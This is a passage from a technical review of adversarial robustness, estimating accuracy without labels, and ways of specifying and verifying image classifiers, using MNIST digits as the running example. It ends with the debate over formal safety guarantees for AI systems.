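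Other attacks leave the label intact. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled pictures from ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, after a program had covered them with geometric patterns. The people were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, so networks that fail on these pictures are making real mistakes. The accuracy of most of the networks tested often fell sharply.

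Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, questions whether training for robustness causes networks to keep their answers after an image has changed too much. Borji's program makes very large changes to an image without changing the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that five people could recognise fell from 88% after slight changes to about 8% after the largest, while the network still gave the original label every time. A network trained for robustness behaved the same way, and robust accuracy did not predict resistance to these changes.

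This limits what the MNIST results can explain but doesn't contradict them. Most of Borji's strongly altered photographs showed nothing recognisable, so they aren't invariance adversarial examples, which must show a different class. The changes were also far larger than any ε in a robustness proof. On MNIST, a second network still classified 94% of the digits correctly after the largest changes, which suggests most had not become other digits.

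Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which received different labels from two of four robust classifiers trained on the photo collection ImageNet. One classifier might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

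The average of about 50% follows from the design, since exactly one classifier in each pair must match the person's choice. The more informative results are that no classifier did noticeably better than the others and that people agreed so well on pictures that divided the networks. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

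The pictures were not small alterations of labelled photographs, so they don't show mistakes inside an ε-ball. They also don't show that robust training makes agreement worse, because the study included no ordinary networks for comparison. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Golan and colleagues that compared robust and ordinary networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the two kinds classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust network.

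## Whether stability predicts accuracy on unlabelled images

A digit classifier in use receives images that nobody has labelled. Its operators can measure how often small changes alter its answers, but not how often the answers are right. Three separate claims might let them infer accuracy from stability:

- For a given classifier, stable answers are right more often than unstable ones.
- Among several classifiers, the more stable ones are more accurate.
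- Training a classifier to be more stable makes it more accurate.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. The kind of change also matters. Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberately harmful changes, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended ones such as blur or a shift in brightness. Most studies of whether stability predicts accuracy use rotations, crops and similar changes, whereas MNIST verifiers search for the worst change in an ε-ball.

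### An estimate from stable and unstable answers

In an invented example, a researcher tests a classifier on labelled digits. It is right on 99.5% of the images around which its answer is stable and on 60% of the others. On a new batch of unlabelled digits, its answer is stable around 94% of the images. If the two rates still hold, its accuracy on the new batch is

0.94 × 0.995 + 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.971, or 97.1%.

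Only the 94% comes from the new images. The table shows the true accuracy if the other two rates have changed.

| Right when stable | Right when unstable | Accuracy on the new batch |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 60% | 97.1% |
| 99.5% | 40% | 95.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 40% | 91.7% |

A drop of 4.5 points in the first rate distorts the estimate more than a drop of 20 points in the second, because nearly all the images are stable. The most harmful errors are therefore stable wrong answers, which a stability test can't detect.

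How often stable and unstable answers are right usually can't be calculated from published robustness figures, because robust accuracy counts a mislabelled image as a failure whether or not its label is stable. The network that Tjeng and colleagues analysed at ε = 0.1 mislabelled 1.89% of the MNIST test images. It labelled another 2.49% correctly, but these had counterexamples nearby. If all the mislabelled images also had counterexamples, stable answers were right 100% of the time and unstable ones 57%. If none did, stable answers were right 98.1% of the time and unstable ones 100%, so stability would have predicted slightly lower accuracy. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since mislabelled digits tend to have narrow margins.

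### When the borrowed rates stop holding

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind estimating accuracy without labels, which is that the mix of images may change but the probability of each label for a given image does not.

Even then, the two rates can change. Suppose that 90% of the stable labelled images are neat digits, which the classifier gets right 99.9% of the time, and 10% are untidy ones, which it gets right 95.9% of the time. Its accuracy on the stable labelled images is then 99.5%. If half of the stable images in the new batch are untidy, its accuracy on them falls to 97.9%. A researcher who can measure neatness without labels can correct for this by importance weighting, which here means counting each untidy labelled image five times as heavily and each neat one a little over half as heavily.

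Weighting doesn't help if the assumption is false. Suppose the classifier learned from writers who draw a 1 as a plain vertical line, and the new batch comes from people who add a long upstroke. Many of their 1s may look just like the first group's 7s. The classifier will label them 7, perhaps very stably, and nothing in the images shows that the same shape now stands for a different digit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that more unlabelled images describe the new batch more precisely but can't show which possible labelling is correct. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) notes that any claim about accuracy without labels needs some assumption.

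A researcher can test the assumption by labelling 200 stable images from the new batch. They would expect the classifier to make one mistake if its accuracy on stable images is still 99.5%, and ten if it has fallen to 95%.

### Comparing classifiers by their stability

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (2022), Ng, Cho and colleagues tested whether more stable classifiers are more accurate. For each test image, they made ten altered copies, ran the classifier on each, and recorded the share that received the most common answer. If the classifier classifies eight copies of a 7 as 7 and two as 1, the image scores 0.8. The classifier's score is the average over all the images, and it requires no labels. They later renamed this measure neighbourhood invariance.

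They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, 268 for images and the rest for text. The image classifiers learned from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a similar set of photographs) or SVHN (the house numbers). They used MNIST only to test the networks trained on SVHN, and the paper gives no separate result for it. The table shows how well each way of altering the images predicted accuracy on datasets other than the training set. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the prediction explains.

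| Basis of the prediction | R² | Average error in predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (a random change such as a rotation or a shift in colour) | 0.892 | 3.97 points |
| Flips and crops | 0.361 | 6.03 points |
| Erasing a patch | 0.303 | 5.97 points |
| The network's confidence, with a threshold set on labelled data | 0.629 | 4.38 points |

Stability predicted accuracy well for one set of changes and poorly for the other two. The crops could keep as little as 8% of the picture and the erased patch could cover a third of it, so these changes may often have removed the object. There is no reason to expect a classifier's answer to stay the same when the object is gone. Whoever chooses the changes must therefore already know fairly well which ones preserve the correct label.

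Two features of the design make the result less useful to someone without labels. Ng and colleagues converted stability scores into predicted accuracies using a straight line fitted to other classifiers, whose accuracy on the same test set they had measured with labels. They also trained each network until it fitted its training data, usually to about 99% accuracy, and discarded any that failed to do so. This excludes the constant classifier, which is perfectly stable, and anything like it.

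Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. They rotated each photograph by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or removed its colour. If the network's answer changed, the photograph scored zero. Otherwise it scored the geometric mean of the network's confidence before and after, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. For rotations, this score's correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 on both ordinary and unusual photographs, after a rescaling that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%.

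The score combines stability with confidence. When Deng and colleagues counted only whether the answer stayed the same, the correlation was weaker on the unusual photographs. They also looked at fourteen networks of one design trained on heavily altered pictures, including five trained on worst-case pixel changes. These networks followed the general trend on two test sets but not on a third, made up of photographs chosen because a network had misclassified them. The test would also need changing for MNIST, because a 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9.

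Stability against worst-case pixel changes seems to be a much poorer guide to which of several classifiers is more accurate. On MNIST, networks trained in the ordinary way classify nearly every digit correctly but have no robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, while some robust networks are less accurate. The ten networks that Le and Cao trained from different seeds had almost identical accuracy, but the share of images on which each was proved robust varied enormously.

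### One classifier on several batches

People who run a digit reader usually have one classifier and want to know whether it will do worse on this month's images than on last month's. Ng and colleagues tried the equivalent with text, using each classifier's stability on several test sets to predict how the sets would rank by its accuracy. The rank correlations were between 0.01 and 0.57, depending on the task, the network and the kind of change. Ng and colleagues suggest that the best level of stability differs between kinds of text, so a score that is high for one kind may be low for another.

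Deng and colleagues found the opposite for photographs. They ran networks on many artificially damaged versions of the same ImageNet pictures, and the correlation between score and accuracy was above 0.9 for each of the six networks they report. The damage did not change the correct labels, and the versions differed mainly in how hard they were to recognise. The sets of text differed in subject matter, which is more like the difference between groups of writers. The result from Deng and colleagues is therefore good evidence about batches that differ in scan quality, but weaker evidence about batches from different writers.

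### Disagreement between training runs

Another form of stability is whether an image gets the same answer when the classifier changes. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained two networks of the same design on the same images, varying only the random starting weights or the order of the images, and counted how often their answers differed on unlabelled test images. If each network is wrong on 10% of images, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of images, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they are wrong on different images. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate.

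They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the networks were also trained on separate sets of images, their average error was 33.6% and they disagreed on 34.8% of the test images.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the training runs, taken together, are calibrated. This means that among the images on which 80% of runs give a certain answer, the answer is right for 80%. With two possible labels, A and B, consider the images that 80% of runs label A:

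- Two random runs disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
- If A is correct for 80% of these images, a random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
- If A is correct for only 60% of them, a random run is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44.

The runs disagree equally often in both cases, so disagreement can't show whether they are calibrated. That takes labels.

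Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, therefore call the method circular. To use it, a researcher must know that the networks are calibrated on the new images, and anyone with the labels to check this could measure the error directly. They also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, where some of the images come from another source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new images resemble the training images.

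Operators could still use disagreement between the networks to choose which images to send to a person, even if they can't reliably estimate accuracy from it. In the same experiment, the error rose almost in a straight line on both datasets as Kirsch and Gal added images on which the networks disagreed more.

### Recent tests of label-free estimates

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison so far, testing ten methods on 1,444 trained networks and 29 datasets that differ from the training data. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the networks' actual accuracies. For the neighbourhood measure of Ng and colleagues, the correlation was above 0.7 on 15 of the 27 image datasets and below zero on four. It was 0.818 on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 pictures but −0.786 on chest X-rays from a group of patients that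 networks often misdiagnose, where the more stable networks tended to be less accurate.

Yu and colleagues explain such failures with a set of celebrity portraits in which most of the blond people are women. Networks learn to use a person's sex as evidence of hair colour and then confidently label blond men "not blond". A network that relies heavily on this shortcut may keep giving the same wrong answer after many small changes. The number of dark pixels in an MNIST digit could have a similar effect if it predicts the label in the training data but not in a new batch.

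*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that includes MNIST. Li and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and estimated the networks' error rates on three other sets of digits: the extended MNIST test set that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed, US Postal Service digits, and house numbers. Their method, FRAP, also uses CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and their captions. It combines the probabilities from CLIP and the digit classifier, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how well the classifier's answer fits the combination. FRAP counts an answer as an error if the fit is worse than a cut-off, which Li and colleagues set using labelled data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error rates.

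| Method | MNIST classifiers | Average of all 18 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between training runs | 25.05 points | 14.87 points |
| Average confidence | 1.97 points | 12.30 points |
| COTT (compares predicted labels with the training labels) | 13.81 points | 6.72 points |
| FRAP with CLIP | 12.42 points | 6.53 points |

FRAP has the best overall average, but on MNIST its error is six times that of averaging the network's confidence. Disagreement does worst on MNIST, perhaps because networks trained on digits with a plain background make the same mistakes on photographs of house numbers. Someone with only unlabelled digits could not have known which method to trust.

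### Whether training for stability raises accuracy

Training a classifier to ignore changes that don't affect the correct label can improve its accuracy. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective* (2021) compares networks trained to ignore different kinds of change. Training to ignore cropping gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, and training to ignore viewing angle gave the highest accuracy on ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects, especially when there was little training data.

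Worst-case pixel changes often have the opposite effect. Among the networks that Tjeng and colleagues analysed, those trained for larger ε had lower ordinary accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that this can be unavoidable, and use a simple model to show why. With convenient numbers, each input consists of 901 values and has the label +1 or −1:

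- The first value equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time.
- The other 900 values are mostly noise. Each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0.1 if the label is +1 and on −0.1 if it is −1.

Each of the 900 values alone is a very weak predictor, but their average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.2 can move all the centres from 0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse, which makes the average nearly always wrong. A change of 0.2 can't turn the first value from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this value is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

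No classifier in this example can have both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy. On ordinary inputs, the first value conflicts with the rest about 5% of the time, and the rest are nearly always right. Under attack, they conflict about 95% of the time, and the first value is right. The conflicting inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier has to choose whether to follow the first value or the rest. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary inputs, its robust accuracy here is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

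The model scores an altered input by its original label, as corrupted-instance risk does. But after the attack, the 900 values together are overwhelming evidence for the opposite label. If an altered input's correct label is the one its contents best support, the attack usually changes that label, and the accurate classifier is right to change its answer. The conflict then comes from a failure of truth proximity, as in Zhang and colleagues' striped example.

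Yang and colleagues reply that real classes need not overlap like this, since the gaps they measured between differently labelled images are wide enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. On this view, robust networks lose accuracy in practice because of the training methods and the limited data. The reply seems right for clear digits at ε = 0.1, but it shows only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may not find it. Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that robust training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when there were few labelled images, probably because having to ignore small changes made up for some of the missing examples.

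### Robust training with unlabelled images

If limited data is part of the problem, unlabelled images can help, because the stability part of robust training needs no labels, as in the bound that Zhai and colleagues proved. A common objective, here in the form given in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, has two parts:

classification error on x + λ × difference between f's outputs for x and for an altered copy of x

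λ sets how much stability counts. Only the first term uses the label of x, but training still needs that term because a constant classifier would make the second term zero.

Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the remaining training images without labels. Adding the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 percentage points over training on the 4,000 labelled images alone, which was more than 95% of the gain from having all the labels.

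In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used a related method. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images, used it to label 500,000 more from the collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and trained a robust network on both sets. Some of the added labels were wrong, but robust accuracy was over five points higher than the best previous result. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was about 90%, several points below what ordinary training achieves.

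Both studies used labelled test images to show that their methods worked. They scored each altered image against the original image's label, so the gains are gains in accuracy only where the alteration did not change the correct label.

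## Attempts to write a better specification

A proof of local robustness covers a small ball around one image. Researchers have tried to write specifications that cover more images or define the right answer more fully. Nobody has a program that defines which images show a 7, so each proposal must get the right answer from another source, such as the stored labels, the program that drew the images, a second network or a measurement of the physical world.

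### Balls that contain no test images

Geng and colleagues call the usual approach "data as specification", because it uses labelled images and their ε-balls in place of a definition of the digits. In their example, one test image of a 1 is 0.5294 away from the closest training image, but the network classifies an image only 0.2 away from that training image as an 8. A verifier can therefore prove robustness around the training image only for some ε below 0.2, so the test image is far outside the ball and the specification does not cover it.

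Geng and colleagues report that the balls around the training images covered none of the test images, so someone could prove robustness around all 60,000 training images without proving anything about the 10,000 test images. The largest ε for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and even the two closest images of any one digit are much farther apart than that.

### Activation patterns

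Geng and colleagues replace the balls with activation patterns. Two images of a 1 may differ a lot in their pixels but still switch many of the same ReLUs on and off. The pattern for a digit consists of a list of ReLUs that must be on and a list of ReLUs that must be off. The remaining ReLUs can be in either state. To find the pattern for 1, a program does the following:

1. Run the network on every training image with the stored label 1.
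2. For each ReLU, calculate the share of these images for which it is on.
3. If the share is at least δ, put the ReLU on the "on" list.
4. If the share is at most 1 − δ, put it on the "off" list.

Their small example has six ReLUs and ten training points of one class. Three ReLUs are on for all ten points, two are off for all ten, and one is on for two points and off for eight. With δ = 1, the pattern includes only the first five ReLUs. With δ = 0.8, the pattern also requires the sixth to be off, so only eight of the ten points follow it.

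A lower δ therefore gives a stricter pattern that fewer images match. The table shows this for the MNIST test set, with totals for all ten digits in the last column.

| δ | 1s that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it | Images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 |
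| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | 778 |

Coverage falls quickly because the program tests each ReLU separately. At δ = 0.99, it can list a ReLU even if 1% of the training 1s break the rule, and each of several hundred ReLUs may exclude a different 1%.

Geng and colleagues then used a verifier called Marabou to prove the following property for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99:

f(x) = 1 for every image x that follows the pattern for 1.

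The property has no ε, so it applies to all possible images, including the test image that was 0.5294 from its nearest neighbour. The 959 test images that follow the pattern are 84% of the 1s. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a share of the MNIST data, but it covers only the digit 1. Across all ten digits, 78% of the test images follow their own digit's pattern. The same property does not hold for every digit. On one network, the verifier found an image that follows the pattern for 9 but that the network labels 4.

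The looser pattern at δ = 1.00 covers 99% of the 1s, but the proof fails. Within 0.2 of a single image of a 1, the verifier found images that follow this pattern but that the network labels 0, 2, 8 or 9. Geng and colleagues also proved that no image can follow the stricter patterns of two digits at δ = 0.99, whereas at δ = 1.00 they could construct such an image for every pair.

### Judging a network by its own patterns

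This specification takes its ground truth from the training labels, which determine the images used to build each pattern, and everything else from the network under test. The proof shows that the later parts of f always output 1 when the ReLUs are in their usual states for a 1. If f has learned to classify some narrow 7s as 1s, those 7s may produce the same states, in which case the proof guarantees that f mislabels them.

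In the labelled test set, none of the 8,865 images of other digits follows the pattern for 1 at δ = 0.99. This is good evidence that images of other digits rarely follow the pattern, but collecting it doesn't require a proof. The proof shows that f classifies every image that follows the pattern as a 1. Many of these images show no digit at all, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their regions contain "garbage" images as well as good ones.

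They also show a test image labelled 7 that follows a pattern for 1. They describe the pattern as the verified one, but their counts include no such image at δ = 0.99, so it probably follows the looser pattern. They argue that the label is wrong because the image looks more like a 1 to people, and they show more than two dozen similar cases.

They may be right about many of these images, since MNIST does have some wrong labels. But a real 7 that the network misread could also follow another digit's pattern, so Geng and colleagues had to look at the image to tell whether the label was wrong. Even at δ = 0.99, 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their stored label, while Northcutt and colleagues confirmed only 15 wrong labels. Some of the 24 are probably ambiguous digits or real mistakes by the network.

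Geng and colleagues suggest that the verified pattern could serve as a "machine-checkable definition of digit 1". It would be an odd definition, since it leaves out 16% of the 1s and applies to only one network. A network trained from a different seed would have different ReLUs and need a new definition. The pattern seems more useful as a certificate that an image resembles the training 1s in the ways this network measures.

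### Images from a generator

Another way to cover more images is to generate them with a generative model, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) use a separate model for each digit. They train the model for 8 on MNIST's 8s, so the specification treats every image that model generates as an 8.

If G_c is the model for digit c and z is a random list of numbers, a classifier f is (ε, δ)-robust when, for every digit c,

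Pr[f(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z] ≥ 1 − δ.

δ is the share of random lists on which the classifier is allowed to fail, and ε limits how much the random numbers, rather than the pixels, can change. A small change to these numbers usually gives a slightly different drawing of the same digit. At ε = 0, the definition reduces to accuracy on generated images, which Fijalkow and Gupta call global correctness.

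Five people looked at 100 generated images to check whether the models draw the right digits. They correctly identified 96, and the other four were unreadable or looked like a different digit. The specification is therefore wrong about roughly 4% of its images, so a perfect classifier would score about 96%.

The table gives global correctness for three of their classifiers. One set of generators was trained on the original MNIST digits and the other on a larger set that included rotated, slanted and shifted copies.

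| Classifier | MNIST test set | Generators trained on MNIST | Generators trained on altered digits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, ordinary training | 99.80% | 99.38% | 93.80% |
| Large network, trained on altered digits too | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |
| Network trained for robustness | 99.6% | 98.87% | 93.17% |

The test-set figures may be too high, because the paper also reports 99.90% for a small network, which would beat the best official score that Wagstaff lists. The generated images separate the classifiers better than the test set does, but a higher score on them doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. On images from the first set of generators, the classifiers gave the intended label about 99% of the time, more often than people did in the check. The classifiers may be giving the intended label to some drawings that no longer show that digit, though a sample of 100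 images is too small to be sure.

Measuring (ε, δ)-robustness would take tens of thousands of local robustness checks per classifier. At one minute each, even 10,000 checks take about a week, so Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for two nearby lists of random numbers that generate images to which f gives different labels. One search started from the numbers for a generated 8, repeatedly adjusted them to raise f's score for 3, and succeeded in less than a minute.

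Such a pair proves a mistake only if both images still show an 8. Riccio and Tonella's assessors found that programs based on generative networks often turn one digit into another, so a person would need to check each pair.

The result also depends on the generators' training images. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two sets of generators on separate halves of a larger collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit in each half. The classifiers' scores were nearly the same with both sets, so the choice of particular images matters little when they come from the same source. But adding rotated and shifted digits to the training images lowered the ordinary network's score by more than five points. Neither set of generators provides evidence about handwriting unlike its training images.

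### Scene descriptions

Seshia and colleagues define similarity on a description of the scene. A program called a renderer, R, turns a description s into an image, as in a video game. They call the resulting property semantic robustness:

if s and s′ are similar, then f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) must be similar.

For a self-driving car, the description could list the shape of the road and the nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Moving a cyclist half a metre to the left is a small change to the description, but it changes many pixels completely and puts the image far outside any usual ε-ball. For a digit, the description could be a list of pen strokes and the width of the pen.

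The formula requires only a stable answer. An engineer could also require the correct answer without asking anyone to label the image, because whoever wrote the description has already specified what the scene contains.

The scene description may still differ from what the image shows. A cyclist in the description may be hidden behind a van, and strokes that a programmer intended as a 4 may look like a 9. A proof would cover only the images the renderer can produce, but real camera images contain dirt, glare and objects that nobody thought to describe. Seshia and colleagues leave the meaning of "similar" open and say that much more work is needed on scene descriptions and rendering.

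### Requirements on the whole system

Their other suggestion, specifying the whole braking system instead of the network, takes the truth from physical measurements. They write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

G [car moving ⇒ distance to obstacle > Δ]

G means "at all times", and Δ is the minimum safe distance.

The requirement determines which perception errors matter. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and must stay more than 2 metres from a stationary obstacle. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking more than 27 metres away. A network that misses the obstacle at 60 metres but detects it at 40 meets the requirement, while one that first detects it at 20 metres does not. Seshia and colleagues also point out that some misclassifications matter more than others.

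This doesn't produce a specification for the network. In earlier work, members of the group derived limits on the network's inputs from the requirement on the car, but they describe these limits as a guide to where to search for counterexamples.

The approach also needs a requirement that engineers can measure without reading the image. A mail-sorting machine often has only the handwriting to go by, so specifying the whole machine still requires defining the digits.

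### Specification languages

Most verifiers read a standard format called VNN-LIB, which sets limits on the inputs and outputs one number at a time. Cordeiro and colleagues note that local robustness for an image of about MNIST's size takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The format can't refer to a dataset or to more than one network. It also can't refer to the ReLUs inside a network, so it can't express activation patterns.

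Newer languages remove some of these limits. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the language Vehicle, uses a short program to require that the stored label keep the highest score throughout the ε-ball around every image in a dataset. In the example, ε is 0.005, just over one grey level. The program sends the verifier nine queries per image, one for each wrong digit.

In this specification, only the stored labels give the correct digit for each image. Vehicle reads them from a file, and the rest of the code would work the same way if they were wrong. The language can also express other definitions of robustness, but the tutorial warns that Marabou, the verifier it uses, can't check all of them. Marabou handles only linear arithmetic and allows only one use of a network in each specification.

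*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) describes a language that works with several verifiers. An engineer can write a property involving two networks, and CAISAR merges them and the surrounding arithmetic into one network that existing verifiers can read.

Properties that involve two networks are easier to write than to prove. In one test, the first network's output became the second's input, and the final answer had to stay correct when the original input changed by at most 0.01. Two verifiers ran out of time after an hour, and a third failed to prove the property, probably because it found a counterexample. In another test, the outputs of two networks had to stay within 0.125 of each other for all valid inputs, and every verifier ran out of time. CAISAR also doesn't directly support statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is".

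The language can, however, close a gap between what engineers write and what verifiers check. The rules for ACAS Xu, the aircraft system, use units such as feet, but its networks take rescaled numbers as input. CAISAR can include the rescaling in the specification, so engineers can keep the original units. The translation caused one verifier to report counterexamples to three properties that hold.

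Alberti and colleagues themselves say that writing a functional specification for images is "often impractical—if not impossible". A better specification language only makes it easier to state a requirement that someone already knows how to define.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model could supply the missing definitions from ordinary words. CLIP, for example, turns pictures and captions into vectors, and is trained so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. The similarity between the vectors for a photograph and the phrase "a photo of a metallic object" can then serve as a measure of how metallic the object looks.

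Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, build a specification language on this idea. One of their rules for a classifier of photographs is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

which means that if the network answers "truck", the image must match the idea of wheels more strongly than the idea of ears. They wrote 522 such comparisons for photographs in ten classes, using attributes that people had marked on the images. As a check on CLIP, they measured how often the comparisons held on test images of the right class. The rates for trucks were consistently high, except in comparisons that involved text on the vehicle.

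Analysing CLIP together with the network would be too slow, so Mangal and colleagues fitted a simple formula that estimates CLIP's numbers for an image from the 512 numbers inside the network for the same image. A proof then involves only this formula and the network's last layer, and takes a few seconds. The proof covers a region of possible values for the 512 numbers, which may include combinations that no photograph produces.

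The shortcut makes the judge depend on the network under test, as activation patterns do. In one example, the network classifies a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP gives "plane" when it receives the photograph itself, but the estimate of CLIP's numbers gives "ship" because it comes from the same network.

Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of each concept, and they use only concepts that CLIP represents well. Even if CLIP represented every concept perfectly, the rule about wheels would not guarantee correct labels, because a network that calls every car a truck could satisfy it. For digits, the concepts might be "closed loop" and "crossbar", but such rules would have the same exceptions as rules over pixels.

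*ObjectAlign* (2025) applies similar ideas to video and sets two conditions. The numbers CLIP computes for the main object and for the background must each stay stable across frames, and the video must match a temporal-logic version of its text prompt with at least a chosen probability. The first condition is another form of robustness, so an object that is wrong in the same way in every frame could pass. The second treats the prompt as the correct description of the video, but a program must first work out what the frames show, and that program can make mistakes too.

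### Whether real-world properties can be written down

The same difficulty appears in a dispute about proofs of AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee needs a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the system against both.

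They accept that some perception tasks can't be specified directly. Like their coauthor Seshia, they suggest specifying the whole vehicle when nobody can say what correct object detection is. They also allow a logical specification to use a neural network for a concept that is hard to define. A rule such as "never hit a pedestrian" could then be exact except for the meaning of "pedestrian", which a network would have learned from examples.

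Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn about such substitutes. A measure that matches people's judgement in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. A learned definition of a pedestrian would therefore need to be accurate on unusual images as well as ordinary street scenes.

Critics doubt that this can produce guarantees about the physical world. They argue that a proof applies to symbols, and that the models self-driving cars use are rough approximations of real streets. Their manufacturers have every reason to want a proof that the cars will not crash, but no car comes with one. At best, the critics expect guarantees about approximate behaviour over short periods. They also point out that some properties of an image depend on facts outside it. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, so a rule against misleading images can't refer to the pixels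 alone.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

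If ε is 1 in 10,000 and n is 1,000, the guarantee is about 90%. A car that makes ten decisions per second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes, which supports the critics' point about short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues would also have the car check its assumptions while driving and, if they fail, switch to a backup system with fewer safety rules.

The two sides are partly discussing different properties. Dalrymple and colleagues list some narrow properties they consider achievable soon, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, a program can compare them with an order letter by letter, which requires no perception. The critics' objection is much stronger against a broad requirement, such as one that no DNA sequence the machine makes could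 ever harm anyone.

The formula doesn't specify how to find ε for a system that relies on a camera. Engineers would have to test the detector on scenes whose contents they already know to estimate how often it misses an obstacle, and that estimate might not hold on unfamiliar streets.
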